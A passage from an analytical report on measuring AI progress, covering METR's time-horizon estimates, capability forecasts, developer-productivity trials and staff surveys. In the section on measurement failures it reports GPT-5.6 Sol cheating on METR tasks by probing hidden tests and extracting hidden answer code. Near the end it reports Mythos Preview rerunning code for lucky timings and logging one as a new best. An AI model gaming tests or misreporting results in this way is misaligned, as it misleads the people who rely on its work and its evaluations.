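In March, METR corrected a mistake in the third step. The fitting procedure had penalized steep curves (METR, 2026). A curve that is too shallow falls too slowly on long tasks, which exaggerates a strong model's 50% horizon. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Only the last two rows of the table include the correction, so the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 may be slightly larger than shown.

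METR's January collection gave a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. At these rates, task length would grow from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to between 6 and 15 hours for Opus 4.6. METR published the rates a week before Opus 4.6 came out, so this is a fair test, and the measured 12 hours is within the range. The result for Opus 4.5 is also between the lengths these two rates give, but METR had used that model to calculate them. Todd reports that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% success, and on it or slightly below at 80%.

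The time horizons, like the capability indices, show fast progress through the winter of 2025–26 but no clear break. They can't rule out a moderate jump, because the upper limit of the estimate for Opus 4.6 is more than twelve times the lower limit. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that the estimate for Opus 4.6 is twice that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. This looks like an acceleration on METR's graph, but he warns that it could be a statistical artefact. METR's David Rein has also stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

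### How far the doubling times diverge

People who quote METR's trend may mean very different rates. The doubling time is about seven months (196 days) for all models since 2019. Kokotajlo and Lifland revised their estimates of the present rate from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, partly because newer models had stayed on the fast trend. This is how far each rate would take Opus 4.6's 12 hours in two years, counting 167 working hours to a month as METR does:

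| Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon in February 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (models since 2019) | 13-fold | 158 hours, or about 1 working month |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 48-fold | 575 hours, or 3.4 months |
| 4 months (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 64-fold | 768 hours, or 4.6 months |
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 302-fold | about 3,600 hours, or 22 months |

The fastest rate leads to a horizon 23 times as long as the slowest. Whether Opus 4.6 really had a horizon of 8 hours or 12 matters little by comparison, because at the 89-day rate a horizon grows from 8 hours to 12 in less than two months.

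Part of the apparent speed-up comes from a change in the test tasks. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with the old collection of tasks and 131 days with the new one. For models since 2024, it was 109 days with the old collection and 89 with the new one. METR attributes the faster trend since 2023 to lower estimates for older models, such as GPT-4, and higher ones for recent models, such as GPT-5. From the original GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew 26-fold on the old tasks and 61-fold on the new ones. METR thinks the new collection is better overall, but acknowledges that it measures something slightly different.

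The longest doubling time also averages over years when AI companies trained models in quite different ways, so it may be a poor guide to the present. But the shortest depends on a brief period when companies rapidly expanded reinforcement learning from a small base. Once reinforcement learning uses a large share of their computing power, it can't keep growing so much faster than the total.

### Cotra's forecast

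The difference between the slow and fast rates explains most of Ajeya Cotra's change of mind about AI capabilities. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a forecast she made on 14 January, before she joined METR. Her median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of under about 15 hours and a 20% chance of over about 40.

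She had started from Opus 4.5's task length of about five hours. At the long-run rate of a little under two doublings a year, that would have grown to somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She raised her forecast to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster.

Three weeks later Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra doesn't take that number literally and puts more weight on the individual results. Of 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than 8 hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents had also built very large programs, including the C compiler, from exact specifications. With ten months of 2026 left, she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. On 5 March she published a new guess of over 100 hours for the year-end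 horizon.

Cotra's revised forecast does not predict a sudden acceleration. To grow from 12 hours in February to 100 hours at the end of December, the horizon has to double every 108 days, which is slower than the 89-day rate. If Cotra had applied the 89-day rate to Opus 4.5 in January, she would have forecast about 116 hours, but METR published that rate two weeks after her January forecast. Her revision is good evidence that she had relied too much on the slower long-run trend, but not that progress had accelerated beyond the 89-day rate.

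Cotra also predicted that her colleagues would struggle to create tasks long enough to measure such a horizon. In January she had given a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research by itself by the end of 2026. After some doubts, she again thought that estimate was about right, and she still thought it much more likely to happen in the following three to five years. By November she was more alarmed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She also said the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence.

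### Do long projects break down into short ones?

Cotra suspects that time horizons may stop making sense beyond a few weeks. A one-hour task, such as finding out why a test fails, is almost impossible to divide among several people, because each action depends on the result of the last. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, has parts, but they keep affecting each other. For example, the rules of the game depend on how the graphics work, so one person working alone can probably finish it fastest.

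A team can finish a month-long project sooner by writing a design document and dividing the work. In building an online shop, for example, one person can take the checkout page and another the stock list. Projects that would take one person years nearly always have to be divided up, so Cotra wonders whether most of them are really "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat".

If long projects can be divided into shorter tasks, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to do projects of any size. Some agents would manage and divide up the work, others would do the pieces, and all would keep records so that no agent had to understand the whole project. Agents are cheap to run and don't tire of routine work, so they can write far more documentation than a human team would. The measured horizon would then grow faster and faster, since a model that could reliably do the pieces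 could suddenly do projects of six months, a year and ten years.

METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because the problems could be divided among many people. By the same reasoning, a project that divides cleanly into two-week pieces is a collection of two-week tasks. Agents might therefore build enormous programs without ever reaching a time horizon of a year. A colleague of Cotra's proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, which would avoid some of this confusion.

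A reader of Todd's essay makes a good objection to the idea that skill at multi-week tasks leads to skill at much longer ones. A junior developer who can deliver a major feature with little supervision can't necessarily plan and guide a million-line project, because that takes more than building a series of features.

The comparison isn't perfect, since nobody can hire ten thousand tireless copies of a junior developer. But it shows that someone still has to decide what the pieces should be. Cotra similarly concedes that the scheme probably won't fully work, and that dividing a six-month project so precisely that no worker needs the wider context might itself be a two-month task.

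In that case, the agents need only a two-month horizon to do a six-month project. This removes about 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by five to ten months, depending on the doubling rate. An 80-hour horizon would still be too short. The compiler project is consistent with this, since a person had to organise the agents' work.

In a note on the method's limits, one of its main developers at METR (2026) accepts that there is a good argument that growth will eventually be faster than exponential, since an AGI would have an infinite horizon. But he says there is little data on how such growth would look, and that this one assumption can move a leading forecasting model's date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

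### Testing the predictions about Mythos Preview

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* predicted Mythos Preview's time horizon from the model's jump on Anthropic's capability index, before METR published a result. Its two writers assumed that the time horizon had been doubling every three months. At that rate, the 8.6 months of progress referred to in the title equal 2.86 doublings, which would raise the horizon from 12 hours to 87. They called all such numbers extremely uncertain but thought a horizon over 40 hours was likely, partly because Mythos Preview had completed two of three research tasks that Anthropic estimated at more than 40 hours each.

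The figure of 8.6 months was doubtful from the start, since it came from the slope ratio that doesn't match Anthropic's scores. The 7.1 months implied by those scores would give 62 hours. Todd relied instead on the past correlation between Anthropic's index and METR's results, and predicted about 40 hours at 50% success and 6 hours at 80%. The table compares these predictions with a simple continuation of the 89-day trend from Opus 4.6:

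| | Trend continues | Todd | *Over Eight Months* | METR's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 19 h | 40 h | 87 h | at least 16 h |
| 80% success | 1 h 53 min | 6 h | – | 3 h 6 min |

The 50% result doesn't show which prediction is more accurate. A model with a true horizon of 19, 40 or 87 hours would have solved nearly everything in METR's collection, whose longest task is 30 hours, and METR treats any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. The figure of "at least 16 hours" therefore reflects the limit of the test and isn't evidence of either a disappointment or a leap.

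The 80% result is informative because METR has many tasks of around three hours. Todd had said in advance that it was a key figure to watch. Mythos Preview reached 3 hours 6 minutes, about half of the 6 hours he predicted but clearly above the trend. Opus 4.6 had reached 1 hour 10 minutes two months earlier, so the 80% horizon went through 1.4 doublings in that time. If it normally doubles every three to four months, that is four to six months of progress in two months.

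This supports a real jump of roughly two to four months beyond the normal pace, but the evidence has limitations. METR tested an early version of the model, so the one Anthropic announced may have been better. METR fits a single curve to all the tasks, so the shortage of long ones also affects the estimate of the task length the model can complete 80% of the time.

### Where the measurement fails

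The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. Solving one more of the five raises a model's success rate on the longest tasks by 20 percentage points. METR (2026) had already called the enlarged collection "nearly saturated" in its progress report for February.

METR also doesn't know how long humans take to do many of the long tasks. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. When METR compared such estimates with measured times, about 80% were within a factor of four. Errors of that size can inflate results at the top of the range, because some tasks that an expert puts at 16 hours really take 5, and a model that solves one gets credit for a 16-hour task. METR's rough correction for this reduces Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours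 to under 8, though METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

Because of the shape of the fitted curve, failing very easy tasks can raise a model's estimated time horizon. Models occasionally fail such tasks, and the fitting procedure makes the whole curve shallower to allow for those failures. The curve then stays high on long tasks, where there is little data to lower it. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better.

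A handful of tasks can matter just as much. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost 60% of tasks of one to two hours, yet METR put its horizon at 59 minutes because it solved none of two to four hours. The original collection had only 14 tasks between one and four hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop comes from a few machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those problems, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is very good at this kind of problem.

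These flaws affect the estimated length of time horizons much more than their long-run trend. Horizons have grown from seconds to hours since 2019, so a twofold error at one end hardly changes the slope. But a twofold error is as large as the effect being measured when judging whether progress sped up within a few months.

By June 2026, cheating had made even a rough estimate impossible. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model's trial submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends on what METR does with these attempts:

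| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 h | 5 – 40 h |
| Leave out | 71 h | 13 – 11,400 h |
| Count as success | over 270 h | – |

None of the three figures measures what the model could have done honestly. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task, and counting it as a success assumes that it could have. Leaving cheats out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five working years. For someone who wants a working program, the usual rule of counting cheats as failures makes the most sense, because a program that passes its tests only by cheating is of no use to them. METR doesn't regard any of the figures as robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly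 beyond the best existing models.

### Is 50% success too low a bar?

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises METR's tasks and the care taken in its technical paper but rejects the graph's premise. He objects that METR rates a task by how long an expert needs, then rates a model by the tasks it gets right only half the time. A model can therefore be rated at 12 hours while failing half its attempts at tasks of that length, a failure rate few employers would accept from a programmer.

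The headline figure depends heavily on the choice of a 50% success rate. The curve for Opus 4.6 gives a horizon of 12 hours at 50%, just over an hour at 80%, about 18 minutes at 90% and one minute at 98%. The 98% figure is only a calculation from the formula, because the curve fits very short tasks badly. To measure a 99% horizon properly, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, almost none of them faulty.

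METR responds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so the choice of success rate affects the length of the horizon but not the trend. That answers Marcus on whether progress has sped up, but it doesn't justify reading "12 hours" as a day and a half of work that an employer can stop paying for. METR agrees in its note on limits that the figure shouldn't be read that way, since some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating.

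How reliable an agent needs to be depends on how long an engineer takes to check its work. In the earlier example of a 4-hour task, delegation saved time on average at any success rate above 37.5%. So a 50% horizon can be a reasonable guide to which tasks an engineer will delegate, even when it is a very poor guide to what an agent can do unsupervised.

### Cleaner than real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and usually have a result that a computer can score. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists other differences from real work that METR has pointed out. The agents don't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, they rarely have to conserve a limited resource, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. Witkin concludes that we can learn "almost nothing" from the benchmark about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

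That goes too far, because the measurements do show that agents have improved very quickly at a substantial kind of programming. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels. But Witkin is right that the hours don't apply directly to everyday work. METR's human testers came to each task without any background, so a "2-hour task" is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Somebody who knows the project might need much less time. METR has also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

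Newer data suggest that the trend may differ too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's figures on its own staff's work to argue that the 80% horizon for real research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. The figures cover only four months at one company, but if growth remains this much slower, extrapolations from METR's graph will overestimate the length of real tasks that agents can complete, and the error will grow every month.

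METR has been moving away from its original test. METR (2026) used five other tasks to evaluate Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September. One was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. On 20 November, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In the full title, those capabilities are also described as "getting harder to measure".

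*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Recent models such as Opus 5.5 were still "borderline above the bar", an improvement on models from a year earlier, which were "clearly below the bar". METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

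## Can engineers tell how much faster AI makes them?

Engineers are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In the best-known test, which METR ran in early 2025, developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, and developers probably work faster with them now. But when METR tried to repeat the test, so many developers were unwilling to work without AI that the result is hard to interpret. Most of the larger speedups reported since then are people's estimates of their own gains.

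### The trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 developers, who were paid $150 an hour. They all worked on large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and had spent an average of five years on them.

Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none. Most used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their hours, including time spent on changes reviewers requested. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with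 it forbidden.

Because the developers listed the tasks before the coin toss, AI couldn't affect what counted as a task. But with AI allowed, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast. A study that measured productivity by lines of code would have reported a big gain, even though the work took longer.

Becker and colleagues define the effect as the average time with AI divided by the average time without it, minus one. The raw averages give an increase of 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. After correcting for that, they estimate an increase of 19%, with an interval of 2% to 39%. Nobody had expected an increase:

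| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

So a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, and the developers thought it had taken about 80. After months of using the tools, they had changed their estimate of the time saved by only four percentage points.

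The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take long, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They misjudged only how much difference AI made.

A developer has almost no chance of detecting a 19% slowdown from their own tasks alone. Each developer in METR's trial did about 15 tasks, roughly eight with AI and seven without. If task times typically vary by a factor of two around their average, luck alone will often make one group of tasks take 40% longer than the other. METR could detect the slowdown only by combining everyone's tasks. But a developer who had become five times as fast would notice even with so few tasks. The trial is therefore a good reason to ignore an engineer's claim to be 20% faster, but a much weaker reason to ignore a claim to be five times as fast.

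The developers may also have confused easier work with faster work. Some said AI made the work easier, and many kept using Cursor. Screen recordings showed that when they could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output or doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues couldn't establish whether the developers had accepted slower work because it was easier.

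### Was it only a learning curve?

When the trial came out, Willison suspected that it mainly showed how long people take to learn AI tools. More than half of the participants had never used Cursor. A quarter of all participants did get faster with AI, including the only one with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience.

Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, replied that earlier studies had found gains among developers with no more experience than the trial's participants. Over 90% of the participants had used language models before, and outside reviewers had considered using them the important skill until they saw the result. Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. Rush accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to develop, which the trial couldn't test.

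He also pointed out that people who rely on AI for a long time may get worse at programming without it. If they took part in a trial, they would then show a larger gain from AI, partly because they had become slower without it. This problem has grown since 2025, as some engineers now say they no longer write code themselves.

The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The participants knew their projects extremely well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were also large and old, with many unwritten conventions that weren't available to the models. Becker and colleagues said that their results were consistent with large gains on small new projects, and that better models might soon speed up even developers like these. The more important finding for the present debate is that, after months of practice, the developers still believed AI made them faster.

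### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Interval | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|---|
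| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

*Vibe Coding*, a review from August 2026, wrongly describes the estimate for the original developers as essentially unchanged. The estimate went from 19% slower to 18% faster. If the intervals are the usual 95% ones and the two samples are independent, a change that large would happen by chance only about one time in forty. Still, both new intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out that AI made no difference.

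Neither interval comes close to a doubling of speed, which would be a −50% change in task time. Some developers may still have doubled their speed, since they kept some of the tasks best suited to AI out of the trial. In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of them said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand, because the coin toss might require doing them without AI.

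Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 2 hours each by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and two take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours with AI. All ten would take 56 hours by hand and 18.4 hours with AI, a saving of 67%. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, it can measure only the 10% saving on the other eight.

The 67% may be misleading too. If the developer would never have spent 40 hours on those two tasks, AI has produced two extra pieces of work rather than saved 40 hours, and that work may be worth a lot or very little.

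Some developers also refused to take part, or dropped out, because they would have had to do half their work without AI. These were probably the people who expected the most from it. Others submitted tasks but didn't finish them when the coin toss ruled out AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. If the unfinished tasks were long ones, the measured average time without AI is too short. Developers who ran an agent on one task while working on another also found it hard to say how long each had taken.

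METR thinks these problems make its estimate a lower bound on the real gain, though it says the missing people and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the bias. It believes AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The estimates also cover the whole period from August, so they don't isolate the effect of Opus 4.5 in November.

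The refusals do show that many developers strongly preferred working with AI. They gave up paid work on projects of their own choosing to avoid working without it. One compared working without AI to trying "to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. METR thinks they refused mainly because they now expected more help from AI. But METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so some might have taken part at the old rate.

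The refusals don't show how much time AI saves, because developers may also value it for saving effort. In the first trial, many developers kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down. A tool that saved 10% of the time and most of the effort could lead to the same refusals as one that saved 80% of the time.

METR has proposed several ways around the problem, and each has a drawback. It could set the tasks itself so that developers couldn't withhold any, but then they wouldn't be doing their own work. It could have each developer work either entirely with AI or entirely without it, but even more people might refuse to work without it. Shorter trials with higher pay might keep more developers but would cost more.

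### Faster work and more valuable work

METR also surveyed 349 people in technical jobs between February and April 2026. They included 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 people who had founded or managed a company or team. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

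The wording of the questions affected the answers more than METR expected. METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value of their work they could have produced without AI. METR had intended the first and third questions to give equivalent answers, but the answers differed noticeably.

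METR uses the example of an academic who builds a website with AI to explain why speed and value differ. Suppose the academic spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on the site, which would have taken 120 hours by hand, and the other 36 hours on ordinary work without AI. Doing all of that week's work without AI would have taken 156 hours, or 3.9 times as long. But if the academic would never have spent three weeks building a website, the only gain is a slightly nicer site, and the week's research isn't 3.9 times as valuable.

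METR has several reasons to doubt even the figures for value. It invited many people by email, and only about 2% of them replied, so those who did may have had unusually strong opinions about AI. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code, so the group was not typical of technical workers. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing about the first trial may have made them more realistic, or it may have made them overcorrect.

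METR also examined the seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from only two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others made claims about agents that METR found hard to believe. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected that the quantity of work had risen more than its value. The last two gave too little information to judge.

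To METR's knowledge, the first trial is the only study that has measured developers' speed and asked the same people to estimate it. It's tempting to use it to correct other people's estimates, but the correction depends on what kind of error people make. The developers thought that AI had reduced their time to 80% of what it would have been, and the true figure was 119%. That means they underestimated their time with AI by a factor of about 1.5, or by 39% of the time the work would have taken by hand. Here is what each kind of error would do to larger claims:

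| Claimed speed | If people are always wrong by the same factor | If people are always wrong by the same share of the time by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times (the first trial) | 0.84 times | 0.84 times |
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 times | 2.0 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 times | 6.7 times | 2.0 times |

Both corrections fit the 16 developers equally well, and possibly neither applies to people who use 2026 models. If someone claims to be ten times as fast, the corrections put the true figure anywhere from two to nearly seven times. So the first trial shows that such claims may be badly wrong, but it doesn't show by how much.

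The median respondent thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected it to make their work 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027. The increase was 54% in the first year and was expected to be 25% in the second. Respondents may have misremembered 2025 or been too cautious about 2027. But the typical respondent, who used these tools a lot and believed in large gains, wasn't predicting the kind of acceleration that would bring AGI within a year or two.

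METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. Being willing to give up a lot would fit with large gains from AI, but METR considers this weak evidence. Some people offered more than they earned, and METR had Opus 4.6 guess respondents' salaries. Employees also don't receive most of the value of what they produce, so what they would pay is a poor guide to the gain.

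### Why the time saved on chosen tasks is too high

Records of how people used an agent avoid some of the problems with relying on memory. In a small study, METR used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. An AI model read a condensed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand. METR compared this estimate with the time the person spent, which it measured by counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message.

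By this measure, the seven people did their Claude Code tasks about 1.5 to 13 times as fast as an engineer working by hand. METR's researcher calls these figures a soft upper bound on the real productivity gain.

The model's estimates of how long the work would take by hand are probably too high. METR compared them with 34 human estimates and found they were typically within a factor of two or three, but mostly higher. The estimates were also for a generic experienced engineer, while METR's staff are specialists in much of what they do. Several staff members estimated their own time savings for a few days, and all their estimates were lower than the study's.

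People also use Claude Code for only some of their work. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends 4 hours a day coding with Claude Code at four times the normal speed, and 4 hours in meetings at the normal speed. The coding would have taken 16 hours by hand, so the researcher does 20 hours' worth of work in an 8-hour day and is 2.5 times as productive overall.

Even 2.5 is too high unless the researcher would otherwise have done all 16 hours of that coding. If the job had always consisted of 4 hours of coding and 4 hours of meetings, AI would shorten the coding to 1 hour and the day to 5 hours, making the researcher only 1.6 times as fast. An agent that wrote the code instantly would still leave 4 hours of meetings, so the researcher could be at most twice as fast.

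The gain therefore depends on how much of the work done with AI the engineer would have done anyway. For one person in METR's study, pull requests that they wouldn't have made without AI accounted for about 47% of the estimated time to do the work by hand. If the same were true of the researcher with the meetings, and the extra work was worthless, the gain would fall from 2.5 times to about 1.6. Extra work is seldom entirely worthless, so the real gain would be between those two figures.

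The person with the 13-fold figure ran more than two main agents at once on average, while most of the others ran little more than one. METR can't tell whether running several agents caused the higher figure or whether the extra work was worth much. But its trials timed each task separately, so they may have missed an advantage of running several at once.

### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

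Anthropic has asked its staff about their productivity several times. They use new Claude models earlier and more heavily than almost anyone, so they are unusually well informed but not typical. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, whose best models at the time were Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. They said they used Claude for 59% of their work and had become 50% more productive on average. They estimated that the gain had been 20% a year earlier.

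They also said that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have been done otherwise. More than half thought they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. Some spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to find and clean up its mistakes. Anthropic says merged pull requests per engineer rose by 67% when it adopted Claude Code, and it considers this rough support for the 50%. But a pull request can be any size, so counting them has the same weakness as counting lines of code.

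The responses weren't anonymous, and Anthropic warns that employees may have given flattering answers about the company's own product. Enthusiasts may also have been more likely to respond, and few people can remember accurately how productive they were a year ago.

Anthropic's later surveys appear in its system cards. They were smaller, and it changed both the sample and the questions:

| Date | Model | Who answered | Reported productivity | Could it replace an entry-level researcher? |
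|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Sonnet 4, Opus 4 | 132 staff | 1.5 times on average | – |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 18, mostly very heavy Claude Code users | Median 2 times, mean 3.2 times | None said yes |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 16, from a broader range of jobs | Median 2 times, mean 2.5 times | 5 said yes or likely, none after follow-up |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 18 for the question on replacement | About 4 times | 1 said yes, 4 saw a 50% chance |

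Opus 4.6 may have been an improvement on Opus 4.5 even though the median answer for both was exactly double. Anthropic recruited the Opus 4.5 group mainly from its 30 heaviest users of Claude Code but chose a more varied group for Opus 4.6. If heavy users gain more, this difference could hide real progress. People may also choose a round number like double when they feel much faster but haven't measured anything. With so few people, one extreme answer can change the mean a lot, and the answers about Opus 4.6 ranged from 1.3 to 8 times.

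The figure of about four times for Mythos Preview, twice the median for Opus 4.6, probably comes from a poll of 130 people on Anthropic's Slack that METR mentions. But METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think about the tasks they do now, including those they would never have done by hand. If so, part of the increase comes from new tasks on which AI saves a lot of time but adds less value. All these answers also depend on a comparison with working without AI, which becomes harder to imagine every year.

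The question about replacing an entry-level researcher avoids that comparison, and the answers hardly changed between the two models. For Opus 4.6, 2 of the 16 people said the model could already do the job, and 3 thought it likely within three months with better harnesses and tools. When Anthropic followed up with all five, they had either been thinking of an easier test or became more pessimistic on reflection. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that 1 of 18 people thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and 4 gave it a 50% chance with three months of work on the harness. Anthropic didn't follow up with them, but suspects that those numbers would also have fallen if it had.

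Before any follow-up, 5 of 16 people thought Opus 4.6 could do a junior colleague's job, and 5 of 18 thought Mythos Preview could. The share had not risen, even though self-reported productivity had doubled. The samples are tiny and the wording differs, so this is only a hint. Anthropic also followed up with the people who said yes about Opus 4.6 but apparently not with the 11 who said no, so the count could only go down.

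Anthropic describes some of the failures behind these doubts. An employee asked Mythos Preview to write a technical tutorial and requested two fact-checks, but still found errors afterwards. In another case, while trying to speed up a program, the model ran about 160 further experiments, most of which reran the same code to get a lucky measurement. It recorded one of these lucky results as a new best. An engineer who accepted the tutorial or the record without checking would overestimate how much time the model had saved.

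Most of the Opus 4.5 group would rather have lost the model than Claude Code, which suggests that a good part of their productivity gain was already available before Opus 4.5. Anthropic's conclusion that the harness contributed more than the model is too strong, because someone who loses Opus 4.5 can presumably go back to an older Claude model in the same harness. That is a much smaller loss than having no model at all.

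Anthropic also asked the Opus 4.6 group to compare recent models. None thought that the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than that from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. Engineers can make this comparison more reliably than they can estimate how much AI speeds them up, because they had used all three models within a few months and didn't have to imagine working without AI. The result supports the many engineers who singled out Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.5 was also a larger and more expensive kind of model than Sonnet 4.5, so anyone who switched between them would have noticed the effect of that difference as well as two months of progress.

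## Do software output and employment show the change that engineers report?

Records of finished work, which don't depend on anyone's memory of how long the work used to take, show that programmers now produce far more code and somewhat more finished software. But new apps as a whole get no more use than before. Employment has weakened for young workers in jobs exposed to AI, but similar losses began years before Opus 4.5.

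### Code written

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also gives the baseline for this comparison as 2021–2025. If that is correct, the rise since 2024 would be more than eightfold, because output per engineer was flat until 2024 and climbed during 2025.

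The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of output. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. If the engineer still writes 100 and Claude adds 400, Claude's share is 80% and the total is five times as high. If the engineer writes 20 and Claude writes 80, the share is again 80% but the total hasn't changed.

The share of code written by AI also depends on what people count. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimates that AI wrote about 50% of the company's merged lines, but probably closer to 90% of all useful code, including single-use scripts. Anthropic's leaders also count scripts and experiments when they say AI writes 90% or more of the code.

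Outside the AI companies, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in over 30 million code changes by 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States, and that this has raised developers' code output by 3.6%. If all the AI-written functions had been additional work, output would have risen by about 41%, so most of them probably replaced code that people would have written. The study appeared in January 2026, too early to measure much of Opus 4.5's effect.

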